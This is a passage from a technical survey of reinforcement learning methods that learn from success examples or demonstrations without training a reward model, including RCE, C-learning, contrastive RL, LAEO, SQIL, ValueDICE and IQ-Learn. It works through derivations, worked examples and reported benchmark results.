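C(s, a)/(1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) p_now(s) + γ E[ C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′)) ]

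The odds take the place of the Q-function, and (1 − γ) p_now(s) takes the place of the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues' Lemma 4.2 shows that in a tabular setting, where every state-action pair has its own adjustable number, RCE's average update is the same as value iteration with this reward. Value iteration repeatedly replaces each Q-value with the right-hand side of its Bellman equation.

The proof adds up the labels on a single pair. For each unit of label 0, the pair receives label 1 with weight (1 − γ) p_now(s) from the success examples and γE[w] from the next-step predictions. The best-fitting output is the share of label 1 in the total, so the odds become

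(1 − γ) p_now(s) + γ E[w]

which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

RCE therefore has a reward function in the mathematical sense, p_now(s), but it never estimates or computes it. The success examples affect the classifier only through their label and weight.

A comparison with an ideal two-stage method narrows the claim that RCE removes the biases of a separate reward model. Suppose a two-stage method trained its success classifier perfectly and used the odds as the reward, without taking logarithms. Given the same data and the same assumption about the success examples, its ideal Q-function would be proportional to RCE's, so it would prefer the same actions. RCE's advantage therefore has to come from avoiding the errors of an imperfect reward model, or from how the two methods behave during training, rather than from the objective itself.

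The implicit reward can be recovered after training by rearranging the Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = C(s, a)/(1 − C(s, a)) − γ C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′))

(With random transitions, the last term needs averaging over next states.) In the chain, this gives 0 at A, 0 at B and 0.1 at G, as it should. But small errors in C distort the recovered reward. If the output at B were 0.5 instead of 0.4737, the recovered reward would be 0.1 at B, the same as at G, and −0.09 at A. Someone inspecting these numbers would conclude that B solves the task. A separately trained reward model avoids this problem because its score for a state doesn't depend on predictions for the next one. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried pushing the implicit reward towards zero or into the range from 0 to 1 during training, and saw no benefit.

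### What the guarantees cover

RCE converges in the tabular setting because value iteration does. Each pass multiplies the largest error in the odds by at most γ. At G in the three-state chain, for example, the error falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that if C is the ideal classifier for a policy π, a new policy that picks the action with the highest C in every state has a discounted success probability at least as high as π's. Changing only the first action can't lower this probability, because the new action is at least as good on average as the one π would pick. The same argument applies at every later state.

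These results depend on conditions that the robot experiments don't meet:

- **Exact updates.** The convergence result concerns the average update in a table. RCE uses a neural network, in which changing the prediction for one state also changes it for others.
- **An ideal classifier.** The improvement result requires the correct odds for the current policy. In practice, the policy changes long before the classifier has caught up with it.
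- **Fixed data.** The analysis treats the transitions as a fixed dataset, while the algorithm adds new ones in every round.

Using a neural network is probably the most serious of these gaps. Even when success examples replace the reward, learning can diverge because it still combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and an approximate value function, a combination commonly called the deadly triad (*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*). RCE and the methods it was compared with also failed on image-based versions of Eysenbach and colleagues' harder tasks, which they suspect is because Q-functions are difficult to learn from high-dimensional inputs.

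RCE has a safeguard that ordinary Q-learning from examples lacks. Success examples have a target of 1, while recorded steps have a target of y = γw/(1 + γw), which is always below 1. The network can still predict a higher value for an unfamiliar state than for a success example, because the safeguard limits only the targets.

### The constant that the main loss drops

The full derivation in the appendix to Eysenbach and colleagues' paper multiplies the success-example term by κ, the share of states that solve the task. The main text sets κ to 1, on the grounds that any other value only rescales the predictions and doesn't affect the resulting policy. The released code also omits κ.

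The effect is easy to calculate. Without κ, the success examples have 1/κ times their proper weight, so the implicit reward becomes (1 − γ) p_now(s)/κ. The Bellman equation is linear in the reward, so every value grows by the same factor. If the three states of the chain are equally common in the data, κ is 1/3 and the odds triple:

| State | Odds with κ | Output with κ | Odds without κ | Output without κ |
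|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.4475 | 2.43 | 0.708 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4737 | 2.7 | 0.730 |
| G | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |

The main loss estimates the discounted success probability divided by κ, so the odds can exceed 1. Dividing by κ doesn't change the order of the states, or the order of any two policies judged on the same data, because both scores contain the same factor. Eysenbach and colleagues are therefore right that κ doesn't matter for these rankings.

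It can matter for optimisation, however, because the policy maximises C, which flattens out as the odds grow. If only one recorded state in a thousand solves the task, the odds at G, B and A are 1,000, 900 and 810, and the outputs are 0.9990, 0.9989 and 0.9988. The gap between G and B shrinks from 0.026 to 0.00011. RCE also gives the policy a small bonus for randomness, with a coefficient of 0.0001. If two actions had the outputs at G and B, the optimal policy under this bonus would pick the better action only about three times as often as the worse one. With κ included, it would pick the better one practically every time. This calculation assumes an ideal classifier, and a real network may not reach such extreme odds.

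The factor also changes during training. As the arm succeeds more often, κ rises and RCE's predictions for the same state fall, much as the reward from a retrained classifier does. A lower prediction late in training therefore doesn't mean the policy has become worse. If episodes end as soon as the task is solved and the buffer contains no steps from solved states, no training data lowers the output at those states below 1, so the ideal odds have no upper limit. Most of Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated robot-arm tasks instead ran for a fixed 151 steps.

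Since F can't exceed 1, Eysenbach and colleagues tried restricting the classifier's outputs to the range from 0 to 0.5, and saw no change in performance. In the chain, this cap would hold G at 0.5 and return B and A to their correct values, even without κ. The cap works there because every success state has the same p_now and stays solved. Shifting and stretching w alone to fill the range from 0 to 1 substantially hurt performance. This rescaling changes the next-step prediction relative to the success examples, so it no longer cancels out.

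### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For RCE, a prediction of 0.8 should mean a discounted success probability of 0.8. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the predictions "were not well calibrated but nonetheless produced an effective policy", and compare this to the poor calibration that earlier work found in ordinary Q-functions.

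Dropping κ would make the predictions too high, but on one task, moving an object between bins, they were too low. Eysenbach and colleagues then used the higher of the two classifiers' outputs instead of the lower, which substantially improved performance. So at least on this task, the low predictions, or the precaution of taking the lower output, had made the policy worse.

The n-step targets may be another cause of low predictions. RCE's practical version averages the one-step target with a ten-step target based on γ¹⁰w₁₀, where w₁₀ is the odds ten steps later. RCE has no rewards to add for the steps in between, so the ten-step target omits any success during them. For a state that stays solved, this omission compounds with every update, and with γ = 0.99 and κ included, the odds settle at about 0.19 instead of 1. The odds for states leading to it shrink by nearly the same factor, so those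 states keep their order.

Prediction errors harm the policy when they raise some states above others, but not when they scale all predictions equally. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* reports results for agents trained with SQIL, a method that assigns a fixed reward of 1 to success examples and 0 to the agent's own data. In block-stacking tasks, some unfamiliar states had higher predicted values than the success examples, and the policy went to those states instead of the goal. In one case, the arm grasped both blocks at once. On some tasks with a simulated hand, the predictions also severely violated the rule that no state should be valued above the success examples, yet the policies still performed reasonably well.

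Calibration matters more when someone wants to use the prediction itself, for example to stop the arm when success looks unlikely. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) treats calibrating a success predictor as estimating the policy's value. One of its algorithms takes the policy's preferred action when confidence in success is high, and otherwise simulates several candidate actions and picks the one with the highest predicted success. Predictions that only rank the candidates correctly are enough for choosing among them, but not for applying the confidence threshold, which requires a meaningful scale.

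The scale of RCE's predictions is hard to correct with success examples alone. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to correct trained Q-functions by grouping recorded state-action pairs by predicted value and calibrating them against Bellman targets. This method doesn't need the policy's true returns, but Bellman targets include rewards, which RCE doesn't have. Outcome labels would set the scale correctly from the start. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves that one-step bootstrapping recovers the undiscounted success probability when every attempt ends with a label of success or failure.

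Labeling a random sample of states from the replay buffer by hand would give a partial correction with less effort. The share of these states that solve the task is an estimate of κ, and multiplying the classifier's odds by this estimate would remove the error from the dropped constant. The errors from n-step targets and the network itself would remain.

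## Predicting which states will be reached, by contrastive learning

RCE needs the success examples from the first update onward, because all its other predictions derive from the labels they supply. Another group of direct methods first learns from recorded trajectories which states tend to follow each action, and uses the success examples only afterwards. In the drawer example, such a predictor learns that open-drawer states often follow a firm grip on the handle. It also learns what follows from pushing the drawer shut or moving the gripper away, although the task requires neither.

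### C-learning

Eysenbach and colleagues published C-learning in 2020, the year before RCE. It trains a classifier that takes a state s, an action a and a candidate state g, and predicts whether g comes from the future of (s, a) or from elsewhere in the data.

To make a positive example, C-learning takes a recorded step, draws a random delay and looks up the state that many steps later in the same trajectory. Each extra step of delay is γ times as likely as the one before, so the positives follow the discounted state occupancy. With γ = 0.99, the delay averages about 100 steps. The negatives are random states from the data. The ideal classifier's odds are then

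C / (1 − C) = p(g | s, a) / p(g)

where p(g | s, a) is the discounted density of g in the future of (s, a), and p(g) is its density in the data as a whole. An agent that wants to reach g picks the action with the highest odds, and it can ignore p(g), which is the same for every action.

This version predicts the future under whichever policy recorded the data. That is a problem for a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input and behaves differently for each one. A trajectory from an attempt to close the drawer is poor evidence of what the arm would do if its goal were to open it. A second version of C-learning therefore bootstraps, using three labels for each recorded transition:

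- The next state s′ gets label 1, with weight 1 − γ.
- A random state g gets label 0, with weight 1.
- The same random state g also gets label 1, with weight γw. Here w is the classifier's odds for g at the next step, after the action that the current policy would choose there to reach g.

RCE's loss has the same three terms as C-learning's, with success examples in place of next states. C-learning also has an implicit reward, p(s′ = g | s, a)/p(g), which it never estimates.

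The usual alternative at the time was hindsight relabelling, which runs Q-learning on old trajectories as if some other state had been the goal. The user has to choose how often that substitute goal is a random state and how often it is the next state. Eysenbach and colleagues derived that the share of random states should be about (1 + γ)/2, and results on a small navigation task supported this. C-learning doesn't require choosing a ratio, and it predicted future states more accurately than Q-learning did even at the best ratio. Its error was 14% lower than Q-learning's with data from another policy, and less than a third of Q-learning's with data from the policy being evaluated.

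### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, went back to the version without bootstrapping and simplified it. One network turns the state and action into a vector φ(s, a), another turns the candidate state into a vector ψ(g), and their inner product is a score:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Training raises the score of real futures and lowers that of random states, using the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary classifier. The best possible score is the logarithm of C-learning's density ratio:

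f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

So exp(f), multiplied by p(g), is a Q-function for the task of reaching g. The policy learns to choose actions with a high f.

A batch of 1,000 recorded state-action pairs, each with one real future, supplies 1,000 positives. Because the score is an inner product, pairing each state-action vector with the other 999 futures in the batch gives 999,000 negatives without running either network again. The method also needs no target network or second Q-function. On a simulated task of moving an object from one bin to another, it was the only method tested that succeeded from numerical states. From camera images, its success rate stayed below 50%, but none of the rival methods made any progress.

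Later work often uses a different loss, InfoNCE, which trains the network to pick the real future out of a list of candidates. Adding the same number to every score in the list doesn't change the choice, so the scores are correct only up to an offset. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) points out that this offset can depend on the action. Suppose that pulling the handle has a true log ratio of 2 and pushing it has 1. If the offset is 0 for pulling and 3 for pushing, the scores become 2 and 4, and the policy pushes instead of pulling. The paper removes the offset by subtracting the log of the average exp(f) over random states. The problem isn't always serious in practice, since the InfoNCE version did better than the cross-entropy version on three of the tasks Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues tested.

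### From future states to success examples

In contrastive reinforcement learning, a goal is one particular state. But someone who supplies 200 pictures of an open drawer wants the arm to open the drawer, not to match the lighting and gripper position in any single picture. *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages over all the examples. Its method, LAEO (learning to achieve examples offline), again trains the score f with the cross-entropy loss, using a fixed set of trajectories collected by some policy β.

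The derivation makes the same assumption as RCE's, that success examples turn up in proportion to their reward:

r(g) = c · p\*(g) / p(g)

Here p\* is the density of the success examples, p is the density of states in the recorded data, and c is an unknown constant. If the reward is the probability that g solves the task, c is the κ of RCE's derivation. The Q-function of β is the average reward under its discounted occupancy, divided by 1 − γ:

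Q^β(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · ∫ p^β(g | s, a) r(g) dg

Substituting the assumption for r(g) and regrouping gives

Q^β(s, a) = c/(1 − γ) · ∫ p\*(g) · [ p^β(g | s, a) / p(g) ] dg

The bracket is exp(f), and an integral weighted by p\* is an average over success examples, so

Q^β(s, a) = c/(1 − γ) · E_examples[ exp f(s, a, s\*) ]

The constant in front is the same for every action and can be dropped.

In the three-state chain, the discounted occupancy of G is 0.81 from A, 0.9 from B and 1 from G. If the three states are equally common in the data, dividing by 1/3 gives exp(f) values of 2.43, 2.7 and 3. With G as the only success example, these are also LAEO's averages, and they match the odds that RCE produces when its loss omits κ. In general, ideal versions of LAEO and RCE agree up to a constant if they evaluate the same policy. The two methods differ in which policy they evaluate and in what they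 have to learn from the success examples.

LAEO trains its predictor without using the success examples, so a new task needs only new examples. In the chain, the same predictor could score actions by how often they lead to B. Hatch and colleagues tested this with a predictor trained only on data from closing a drawer. They gave it one success example for each of six tasks, including opening the drawer and closing it halfway, and searched at every step for the action with the highest score. The arm had some success on all six tasks, while random actions never succeeded.

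Most of LAEO's experiments average f over the success examples instead of the exp(f) in the formula, which changes which actions the policy favours. Suppose there are two success examples. One action has density ratios of 9 and 0.1 for them, and another has ratios of 2 and 2. The average of exp(f) is 4.55 for the first action and 2 for the second, so the formula ranks the first higher. The average of f is −0.05 for the first action and 0.69 for the second, so the version in the experiments ranks the second higher. Averaging f favours actions that keep every success example reachable, even though reaching any one of them would be enough.

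Hatch and colleagues used the exponential form to test whether LAEO learns what its examples have in common. They trained LAEO with the drawer in five positions, then tested it at those positions, between them and beyond them. In all three cases, it beat a goal-conditioned policy that averaged its actions over the training examples, though both did worst beyond the training range.

### One step of improvement

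LAEO's Q-value measures how well the arm does if it takes action a once and then follows β again. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value improves on β, but it can miss a much better plan.

Suppose the arm can approach the drawer from the left or the right, and β picks each side half the time. From the left, the drawer opens half the time, whatever the arm does next. From the right, it always opens if the arm hooks the handle, but β hooks it only 10% of the time. β therefore succeeds in 30% of attempts. Ignoring discounting, LAEO assigns a value of 0.5 to the left and 0.1 to the right, so its policy goes left and succeeds half the time. A second step of improvement would evaluate the new policy, which always hooks the handle when it is on the right, so the right-hand approach would then have a value of 1.

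An agent that can collect new data takes this second step by acting with the improved policy and retraining on the results. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues prove that each round brings an approximate improvement in a tabular setting, assuming an ideal score. Their proof also assumes that trajectories are discarded if their probability depends strongly on which goal the policy was pursuing. They left this filter out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance.

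LAEO can't collect new data. It could improve its policy over many steps on one dataset by bootstrapping with the current policy's actions, as RCE and the second version of C-learning do, but this would bring back the errors that build up over long tasks. Hatch and colleagues treat the single step as regularisation, comparable to stopping training early. They also train the policy partly to copy the recorded actions, which keeps it even closer to β.

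Another drawback is that LAEO's positives always come from within one trajectory. If some recorded trajectories end with the arm at the handle and others begin there, no trajectory contains the whole task, so no positive links the starting position to an open drawer. Bootstrapping can make that link through the shared state at the handle, but without it the network has to generalise.

The data-collecting policy can also cause errors that more steps wouldn't fix. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes an expert crossing a windy corridor beside lava. The expert can see the wind and moves forward only when it is safe, so nearly every recorded forward move ends at the goal. The learner can't see the wind, so it gives moving forward a high score in any weather, and standard contrastive reinforcement learning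 fails to reach a high success rate. Huang and colleagues trained the score on simulated futures, assuming the worst about whatever the logs didn't determine, and this raised success rates substantially. A learned reward model wouldn't help here, because an ordinary Q-function trained on the same transitions would make the same mistake about where a forward move leads.

### LAEO against learned rewards

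Hatch and colleagues compared LAEO with three other methods. Two of them, ORIL and PURL, learn a reward, ORIL with an ordinary classifier loss and PURL with the positive-unlabelled loss. Both then use that reward in TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that combines a bootstrapped Q-function with copying the recorded actions. The third method, behavioural cloning, only copies the recorded actions.

The comparison covered six simulated tasks: reaching and pushing, each from numerical states and from images, and opening a window and closing a drawer, both from numerical states. The data came from versions of an agent saved at different points in its training, and 45–50% of the trajectories were successful. LAEO and the two reward-learning methods did about equally well on both reaching tasks, and all four methods closed the drawer almost every time. LAEO did clearly better than the others on both pushing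 tasks and the window task. On three tasks with worse data, where only 8–12% of the trajectories were successful, it again matched or beat the others.

Hatch and colleagues then compared LAEO with ORIL on an image-based pushing task, varying the amount of data. LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, whereas ORIL got worse as the number fell. They also trained both methods with 200 success examples and 3,966, 31,271 or 300,578 trajectories. LAEO kept improving as trajectories were added, while ORIL levelled off.

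They had predicted this pattern. Both approaches fit a function on one dataset and apply it to the other. ORIL learns from the success examples what a good state looks like, then labels the trajectories. LAEO learns from the trajectories what follows each action, then evaluates the learned function at the success examples. Predicting the future is the harder problem, and LAEO learns to do it from the larger dataset. The middle dataset contains about 1.5 million steps, while there are at most 200 success examples. ORIL fits its Q-function on those steps too, but every reward in the Q-function's targets comes from a classifier trained with only a few success examples, and adding trajectories doesn't add more of them.

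The test with fewer examples supports this explanation best, because only the reward classifier's task changes between runs. The other results are harder to attribute, because LAEO not only lacks ORIL's reward model but also doesn't bootstrap and stops after one step of improvement. ORIL may have levelled off on the largest dataset because of its Q-function. Hatch and colleagues' comparison didn't include a run of TD3+BC with the true reward, which would have helped to separate these causes.

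Their last test against ORIL was more about bootstrapping than about rewards. They moved the camera so that the gripper hid the block whenever it came down to push. LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and ORIL in 33.9%. Hatch and colleagues had expected LAEO to do better because bootstrapped values are unreliable when the agent can't see the full state. But a hidden block also makes it harder to classify rewards, so this test can't show whether ORIL's bootstrapping or its reward classifier failed.

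### Deeper networks and larger datasets

Hatch and colleagues left very large datasets to future work. Since then, researchers have greatly scaled up contrastive reinforcement learning, though mostly for reaching given goals rather than learning from success examples.

The largest gains have come from deeper networks. Reinforcement learning usually uses networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers on simulated tasks in which the agent collects its own data. They measured how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal:

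| Task | Steps near goal, 4 layers | Steps near goal, 64 layers | Training time, 4 and 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid reaching a target | 12.6 | 649 | 1.5 and 11 hours |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 8.7 and 47 hours |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 and 12 hours |
| Robot arm, harder pushing task | 171 | 410 | 9.7 and 19 hours |

Performance often jumped once the network reached a particular depth. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, but with 16 layers it walked there upright. Deeper networks were also better at combining short pieces of experience. When training covered only starts and goals at most 3 units apart, a 4-layer network completed only the easiest of the longer journeys, while a 64-layer network sometimes completed the hardest, which went around a wall.

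On 8 of 10 tasks, the deep contrastive agents beat every alternative tested: bootstrapped methods, with and without hindsight relabelling, and two forms of goal-conditioned imitation. The bootstrapped methods performed best with 4 layers. Wang and colleagues think the classification loss used in contrastive learning may be part of the reason it benefits from extra depth when the bootstrapped methods don't.

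The gains from depth didn't carry over to fixed datasets. When Wang and colleagues increased the depth from 4 to 64 layers offline, performance fell sharply in two of three environments and rose slightly in the third. In an online experiment that may help explain this, they let one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did far better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. Good coverage of the environment is therefore necessary, but it may not be sufficient, because the deep learner benefited from its depth without collecting any data itself. Offline and online training differ in other unexplained ways. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), which trains contrastive agents on short sequences of actions, finds that online agents do worse when they choose a new sequence at every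 step than when they finish the current one, but offline agents don't.

More data has had mixed results. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested four standard offline methods on up to a billion transitions. Contrastive reinforcement learning did much better than the bootstrapped methods at steering a humanoid through a giant maze, which fits the view that bootstrapping errors grow with the length of the task. All four methods failed completely on a task that involved moving eight cubes.

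*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a contrastive loss to the pretraining of a robot model with about 4 billion parameters, on 167 billion tokens. The goals are written instructions. Because an instruction doesn't occur at any particular time step, the loss weights each recorded step by γ^k, where k is the number of steps left in the demonstration. Compared with an otherwise identical model trained without this loss, the model's success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks was only slightly higher (98.4% versus 97.8%), but it was much higher when the robot started in an unfamiliar position (72.4% versus 56.1%). The robot's controller learns by copying demonstrations and doesn't use the contrastive score to choose actions, so the gain comes from better internal representations.

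None of these three large studies included a method that learns a reward model. In the tasks from Wang and colleagues and from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, the goal is a known state and a simple rule checks whether the agent has reached it, so there is no reward to learn. Their results are evidence about bootstrapping and network size. When a task is specified by examples of success, the evidence that contrastive prediction beats a learned reward still comes from Hatch and colleagues' six simulated tasks.

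## Learning values from full demonstrations without a reward model

Success examples don't include actions, so LAEO and RCE have to infer from other data which actions lead to success. Demonstrations do include actions, and these give information about values even if nobody has defined a reward. For example, if an expert pulls a drawer handle when pushing was also possible, pulling probably has the higher value. SQIL, ValueDICE and IQ-Learn, published between 2019 and 2021, learn values from demonstrations without training a reward model.

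SQIL and IQ-Learn assume that the expert chooses actions with probabilities that depend on a "soft" Q-function:

π(a|s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′), summed over all actions a′

The value of a state is then V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s, a), a smoothed maximum, and the Bellman equation becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. If pulling has a Q-value of 2 and pushing has 1, the expert pulls 73% of the time and V is 2.31.

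Behavioural cloning can fit such a Q-function by maximising Q(s, a) − V(s), the log-probability of the expert's action. But this objective only compares actions within one state, so it doesn't rank states against each other. It also leaves the Q-values arbitrary in states the expert never visited, so the policy isn't trained to bring an arm back to the demonstrated path after it drifts away.

### SQIL

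Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, solve this with rewards that depend only on where a transition came from. SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) works as follows:

1. Put the demonstrations in the replay buffer with a reward of 1 for every step.
2. Run the current policy and add its transitions with a reward of 0.
3. Draw equal numbers of both, and move each Q(s, a) towards its reward plus γV(s′).

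The loss is

L = δ²(demonstrations, 1) + λ δ²(agent's transitions, 0)

where δ²(D, r) is the average of [Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)]² over dataset D, and λ is normally 1. SQIL is direct in the sense that it has a reward but doesn't learn it.

SQIL gives the same pull on the handle a reward of 1 if the expert made it and 0 if the arm did. No Q-function can fit both labels, so minimising the squared loss fits their average. For a state-action pair with density p in the demonstrations and q in the agent's data, the average reward is p/(p + q), which is also the output of an ideal classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart. With a tabular Q-function and unlimited data, SQIL would therefore learn the same Q-function as a two-stage method that used a perfect classifier's output as its reward. SQIL has no second network to train, but its Q-network has to do the generalising that the classifier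 would otherwise do. The fixed labels that came last in Żołna and colleagues' offline comparison were also 1 for demonstrations and 0 for other data.

SQIL has the same problem as the classifier when the agent succeeds. As the arm becomes more like the expert, the average reward for an expert-like step falls towards 0.5. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the loss reached its minimum. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that using a reward that never adapts to the policy removes any guarantee about the result and makes early stopping necessary. Their alternative, AdRIL, gives the agent's past attempts a negative reward that shrinks with each round, and it avoided the collapse in performance they saw with SQIL.

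Another weakness is that every step of a demonstration earns the same reward, whether the arm has opened the drawer or is still reaching for it. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett and colleagues added 200 steps from expert trajectories to 200 success examples, and peak performance fell. They suspect that the agent collected reward in intermediate states that didn't lead to the best final states.

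### Why constant rewards are enough

Expanding the squared error on a demonstrated step shows what the reward of 1 contributes:

(Q − 1 − γV′)² = (Q − γV′)² − 2(Q − γV′) + 1

Here V′ is short for V(s′). The middle term contains Q − γV′, which equals (Q − V) + (V − γV′). The first bracket is the log-probability that behavioural cloning maximises. The second nearly vanishes because of an identity on which ValueDICE and IQ-Learn also depend. For any function V of the state, averaged over a policy's discounted occupancy,

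E[V(s) − γV(s′)] = (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

where s₀ is the starting state. Each later state's value is added once and subtracted once. In the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, a run that starts at A has occupancies of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81 for A, B and G. Give the states arbitrary values of 5, 7 and 2. The differences V(s) − γV(s′) are −1.3, 5.2 and 0.2, and their weighted average is 0.5, which is 0.1 × 5.

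SQIL is close to behavioural cloning with a penalty on (Q − γV′)², the square of the reward that the Q-function implies. Reddy and colleagues prove that the two losses have proportional gradients, apart from a term for the value of the starting state. The penalty passes high values from demonstrated states to the states that lead to them, so the policy favours actions that return a robot arm to the demonstrated states after it has drifted away.

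### ValueDICE

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) introduces ValueDICE, which removes the reward. It shares the usual aim of adversarial imitation, to make the policy's discounted occupancy d^π match the expert's, d^E. A two-stage method uses a classifier's estimate of log(d^E/d^π) as the reward. That estimate requires fresh data after every change of policy, or a compromise such as DAC's use of the replay buffer.

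The derivation has three steps. It first writes the mismatch between the two occupancies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as an optimisation over a function x:

−KL(d^π, d^E) = min over x of { log E_expert[e^x(s, a)] − E_π[x(s, a)] }

The best x is log(d^π/d^E), up to a constant. The average over π still needs fresh data, so the second step replaces x with the difference between successive values of another function, ν:

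x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)]

The action a′ comes from the current policy. By the same identity as before, the average over π then reduces to the starting states, which gives the final objective:

max over π, min over ν of { log E_expert[e^(ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)] }

The ValueDICE objective can be estimated from expert transitions and starting states alone. The optimal ν is the discounted sum of future log(d^π/d^E), where d^π and d^E are the state-action distributions of the policy and the expert. This makes ν a Q-function for a cost, and the policy learns to choose actions that make ν small. ValueDICE is the most literally reward-free of the three direct methods, since it neither learns nor assigns a reward.

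Kostrikov and colleagues tested ValueDICE on a ring of states with demonstrations that covered only three of them. From every other state, the learned policy led back to the demonstrated ones. On simulated walking and running tasks with one demonstration, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC (Discriminator-Actor-Critic) on all but one task.

The objective is hard to optimise because the logarithm sits outside an average, so small batches give biased gradients. For example, if e^x is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the log of the average is 1.61, but estimates from single samples average only 1.10. Kostrikov and colleagues used the biased gradients anyway and found them good enough. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) lists the bias as one of three faults in ValueDICE. The other two are that the change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training,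 and that ValueDICE mixes in replay data when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the matching problem. Kostrikov and colleagues add the same replay data to both sides, so a perfect match with the expert is still the best solution, but this is less helpful when the policy can't match the expert perfectly.

### IQ-Learn

ValueDICE still trains two functions against each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, reduce them to one. They begin with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that scores the expert above every other policy. Ordinarily this means finding the best policy for each candidate reward. But a soft Q-function already determines its own best policy, through the formula for π(a|s), and rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward as well:

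r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

Every Q-function corresponds to exactly one such reward, and vice versa. IQ-Learn can therefore search over Q-functions alone, by maximising

J(Q) = E_expert[ φ(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

A common choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where α sets how strongly the objective discourages large rewards. Maximizing the first term of J raises the implied reward on the expert's steps. The second term lowers the value of the starting states, which is the return the best policy could collect from them under that reward. When Q is stored as a table, J has a single maximum. With continuous actions, the sum inside V becomes intractable, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network to approximate it.

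In the offline setting, Garg and colleagues estimate the second term from the expert's own transitions. J then becomes the log-probability of the expert's actions minus a penalty on the squared implied reward, the same combination of behavioural cloning and regularisation that underlies SQIL. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) likewise treats both methods as regularised versions of maximising the likelihood of the expert's behaviour.

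Garg and colleagues compared returns on simulated robots after training with one demonstration:

| Task | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

DAC trains a reward classifier and ValueDICE doesn't, but neither consistently outperforms the other. Unlike both, IQ-Learn avoids adversarial training, which may matter more here than avoiding a reward model. Avoiding adversarial training can't fully explain the results, though, because SQIL isn't adversarial either, and Garg and colleagues left it out of the table as uncompetitive.

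### Recovering a reward afterwards

IQ-Learn trains without a reward model, but a reward can be calculated from its Q-function afterward. On the hopper task, Garg and colleagues compared recovered and true rewards totaled over whole episodes, and found a correlation of 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for individual state-action pairs on six other tasks. IQ-Learn's average correlation there was 0.53, lower than the 0.66 of AIRL, which trains an explicit reward.

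The tasks differ, but the way errors add up probably contributes too. If a recovered reward is wrong by Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) at each step, for some function Φ, the errors mostly cancel over an episode, even though individual steps can be far off. AIRL tries to remove this ambiguity with its separate function h. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that IQ-Learn's regulariser picks one of the possible rewards, and that identifying a unique one would require an extra condition, such as fixing the reward of one reference action. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so the rewards can't simply be reused in other environments.

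Some later work uses the value function as a route to a reward model. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) extracts one from IQ-Learn's Q-function for arranging components on a chip, where each action has a known next state. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' method, LFIRL (loop-free inverse reinforcement learning), goes further and trains each part only once:

1. Train a diffusion policy, a model that generates actions by gradually removing noise, on the demonstrations. It learns in which direction to change an action to make it more like the expert's.
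2. Fit a Q-function whose slope with respect to the action matches that direction.
3. Add an offset for each state, because slopes say nothing about how states compare. The offset is chosen to keep the implied rewards small and the value of finished episodes at zero.
4. Calculate Q(s, a) − γV(s′) for each transition and train a reward network on the results.
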